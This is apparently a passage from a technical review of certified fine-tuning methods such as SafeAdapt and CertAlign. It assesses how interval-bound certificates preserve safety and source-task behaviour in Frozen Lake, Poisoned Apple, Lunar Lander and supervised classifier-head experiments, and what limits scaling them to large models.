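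That accidental protection might not last. Fine-tuning in Frozen Lake runs for at most 50,000 steps, and it stops earlier if the policy reaches the goal at one of the checks made every 20,480 steps (about ten PPO batches). With more training, SafeAdapt's policies would stay safe, but they could drift further within the box and stop reaching the source task's goal. Ordinary PPO and EWC would probably forget more as well.

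### The task flag

Across the two tables, SafeAdapt had an advantage in actual episodes only in Frozen Lake, where a task flag gives fine-tuning some weights that it can change freely. Poisoned Apple has no flag, and there SafeAdapt earned the same reward as ordinary PPO on both tasks, and both methods were safe in every episode.

The two environments differ in too many other ways for this to show what the flag contributes. The simplest test would be to run Frozen Lake without the flag. But the certificate would then also forbid moves into the old holes in the downstream task, so a good test would need a downstream map that the agent can solve without entering them.

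Poisoned Apple is also easier than it seems from the missing flag. Its input has a code for each square, showing whether the square is empty or holds the agent, a safe apple or a poisoned one. The apples are in different places in the two tasks, so the input is usually enough to identify the task. A policy rarely, if ever, needs different actions for the same input.

Anisimov and colleagues leave the size of the certified region, and how it depends on the network, to future work. They report neither the region's half-widths nor the share of weights that ended at their limits, so readers cannot tell whether the downstream tasks needed most of the region or very little of it. The experiments also stop after one downstream task, so they don't show how quickly the room to learn shrinks over a longer sequence of tasks.

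### CertAlign

CertAlign is meant to fix the weakness that Poisoned Apple exposed by certifying that the policy retains its source-task behaviour as well as its safety. Anisimov and colleagues tested it on Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, where the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. They report that it was the only method to preserve source behaviour "both provably and empirically", while keeping "non-trivial downstream plasticity", meaning some ability to learn the new task.

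A method without a certificate can't provably keep the source behaviour, so the first claim would be true even if another method had kept that behaviour in practice. The abstract doesn't name the methods in the comparison. The second claim is more modest than the same researchers' reported result for SafeAdapt, which matched the best alternative on downstream reward in both main experiments. "Non-trivial" suggests that CertAlign gave up some downstream reward. A loss would be unsurprising, because requiring the policy to keep more behaviour leaves a smaller box. The abstract gives no figures for the size of any loss.

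Lunar Lander would be the more important result because its states are continuous. The abstract does not specify whether the certificate covers whole cells of the state space or only a sample of states. If it covers only a sample, the lander's behaviour in the states between them would not be certified.

CertAlign is almost certainly a workshop paper rather than a main-conference paper. The programme of ICML's *Continual Adaptation at Scale* workshop, held on 10 July 2026, lists Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli together as contributors. ICML limited the main text of workshop submissions to four pages but did not limit the appendix.

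### Evidence from larger networks

The supervised experiments involve much larger models, but the certified part is always small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network only for simple problems such as Split-MNIST. For Split-CIFAR, which divides a set of small colour photographs into a sequence of tasks, they certified only the classifier head, the final part of the network that turns image features into class scores. In their experiments on hate-speech detection and sentiment classification, a frozen language model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the box covers only the linear classifier that turns the embedding into scores.

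The paper reports that its method matched or beat alternatives such as EWC at avoiding forgetting, and gave better guarantees than InterContiNet. The requirement in these experiments is a minimum accuracy on the earlier task. Learning inside the box was still difficult on Split-MNIST without task labels when the search had no data from the next task.

A certified head can be added to a frozen model of any size. Only the output layer's parameters can change, so the interval bounds are exact for each input.

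The limits on each weight can still look very tight. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 entries, each either 1 or −1, and the correct class leads the other by 5. If every weight of both classes can move by up to α, the lead can fall by as much as 2 × 1,000 × α, so α must be below 0.0025 to keep the correct class ahead. But many small changes can add up. On a new input with an unrelated embedding, fine-tuning within the same limits can change the lead by almost 5 in either direction. The same weight changes would typically shift the lead on the old input by only about 0.16, because most of them cancel there.

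This advantage disappears if the old and new embeddings are similar, because a change to the head that helps on one input also affects the output on the other. How well a certified head can learn therefore depends heavily on whether the frozen model already separates the old task from the new one. Embeddings from a good language model probably separate hate speech from film reviews well. They may do worse when the new task requires a distinction the frozen model never learned, which no change to the head can add.

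The supervised requirement is also easier to meet than SafeAdapt's, because the search can allow failures on a few fragile inputs and use the extra room elsewhere. A policy with a certified head could therefore have less freedom than the classification results suggest.

These experiments support a specific use in reinforcement learning, in which a robot could interpret its camera images with a large frozen vision model and choose among a few actions with a small certified head. The developer would fine-tune only the head. Nobody in this line of work has reported such an experiment, but the bounds would be exact for every listed image and the search would take little compute. The main difficulty would be that the bounds cover only listed images, and a robot will never see exactly the same image twice.

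The published experiments with SafeAdapt used networks with two hidden layers and four actions. Fine-tuning the internal weights of a large model would be harder to certify. The vision-language model that Lai and colleagues trained has seven billion weights, about 100,000 times as many as the Poisoned Apple policy, and interval bounds tend to get looser with every layer. If each token counts as an action, keeping one 500-token answer the same under greedy deployment means certifying 500 states. In each state, the right token must score higher than perhaps 100,000 others for every setting of the weights in the box.
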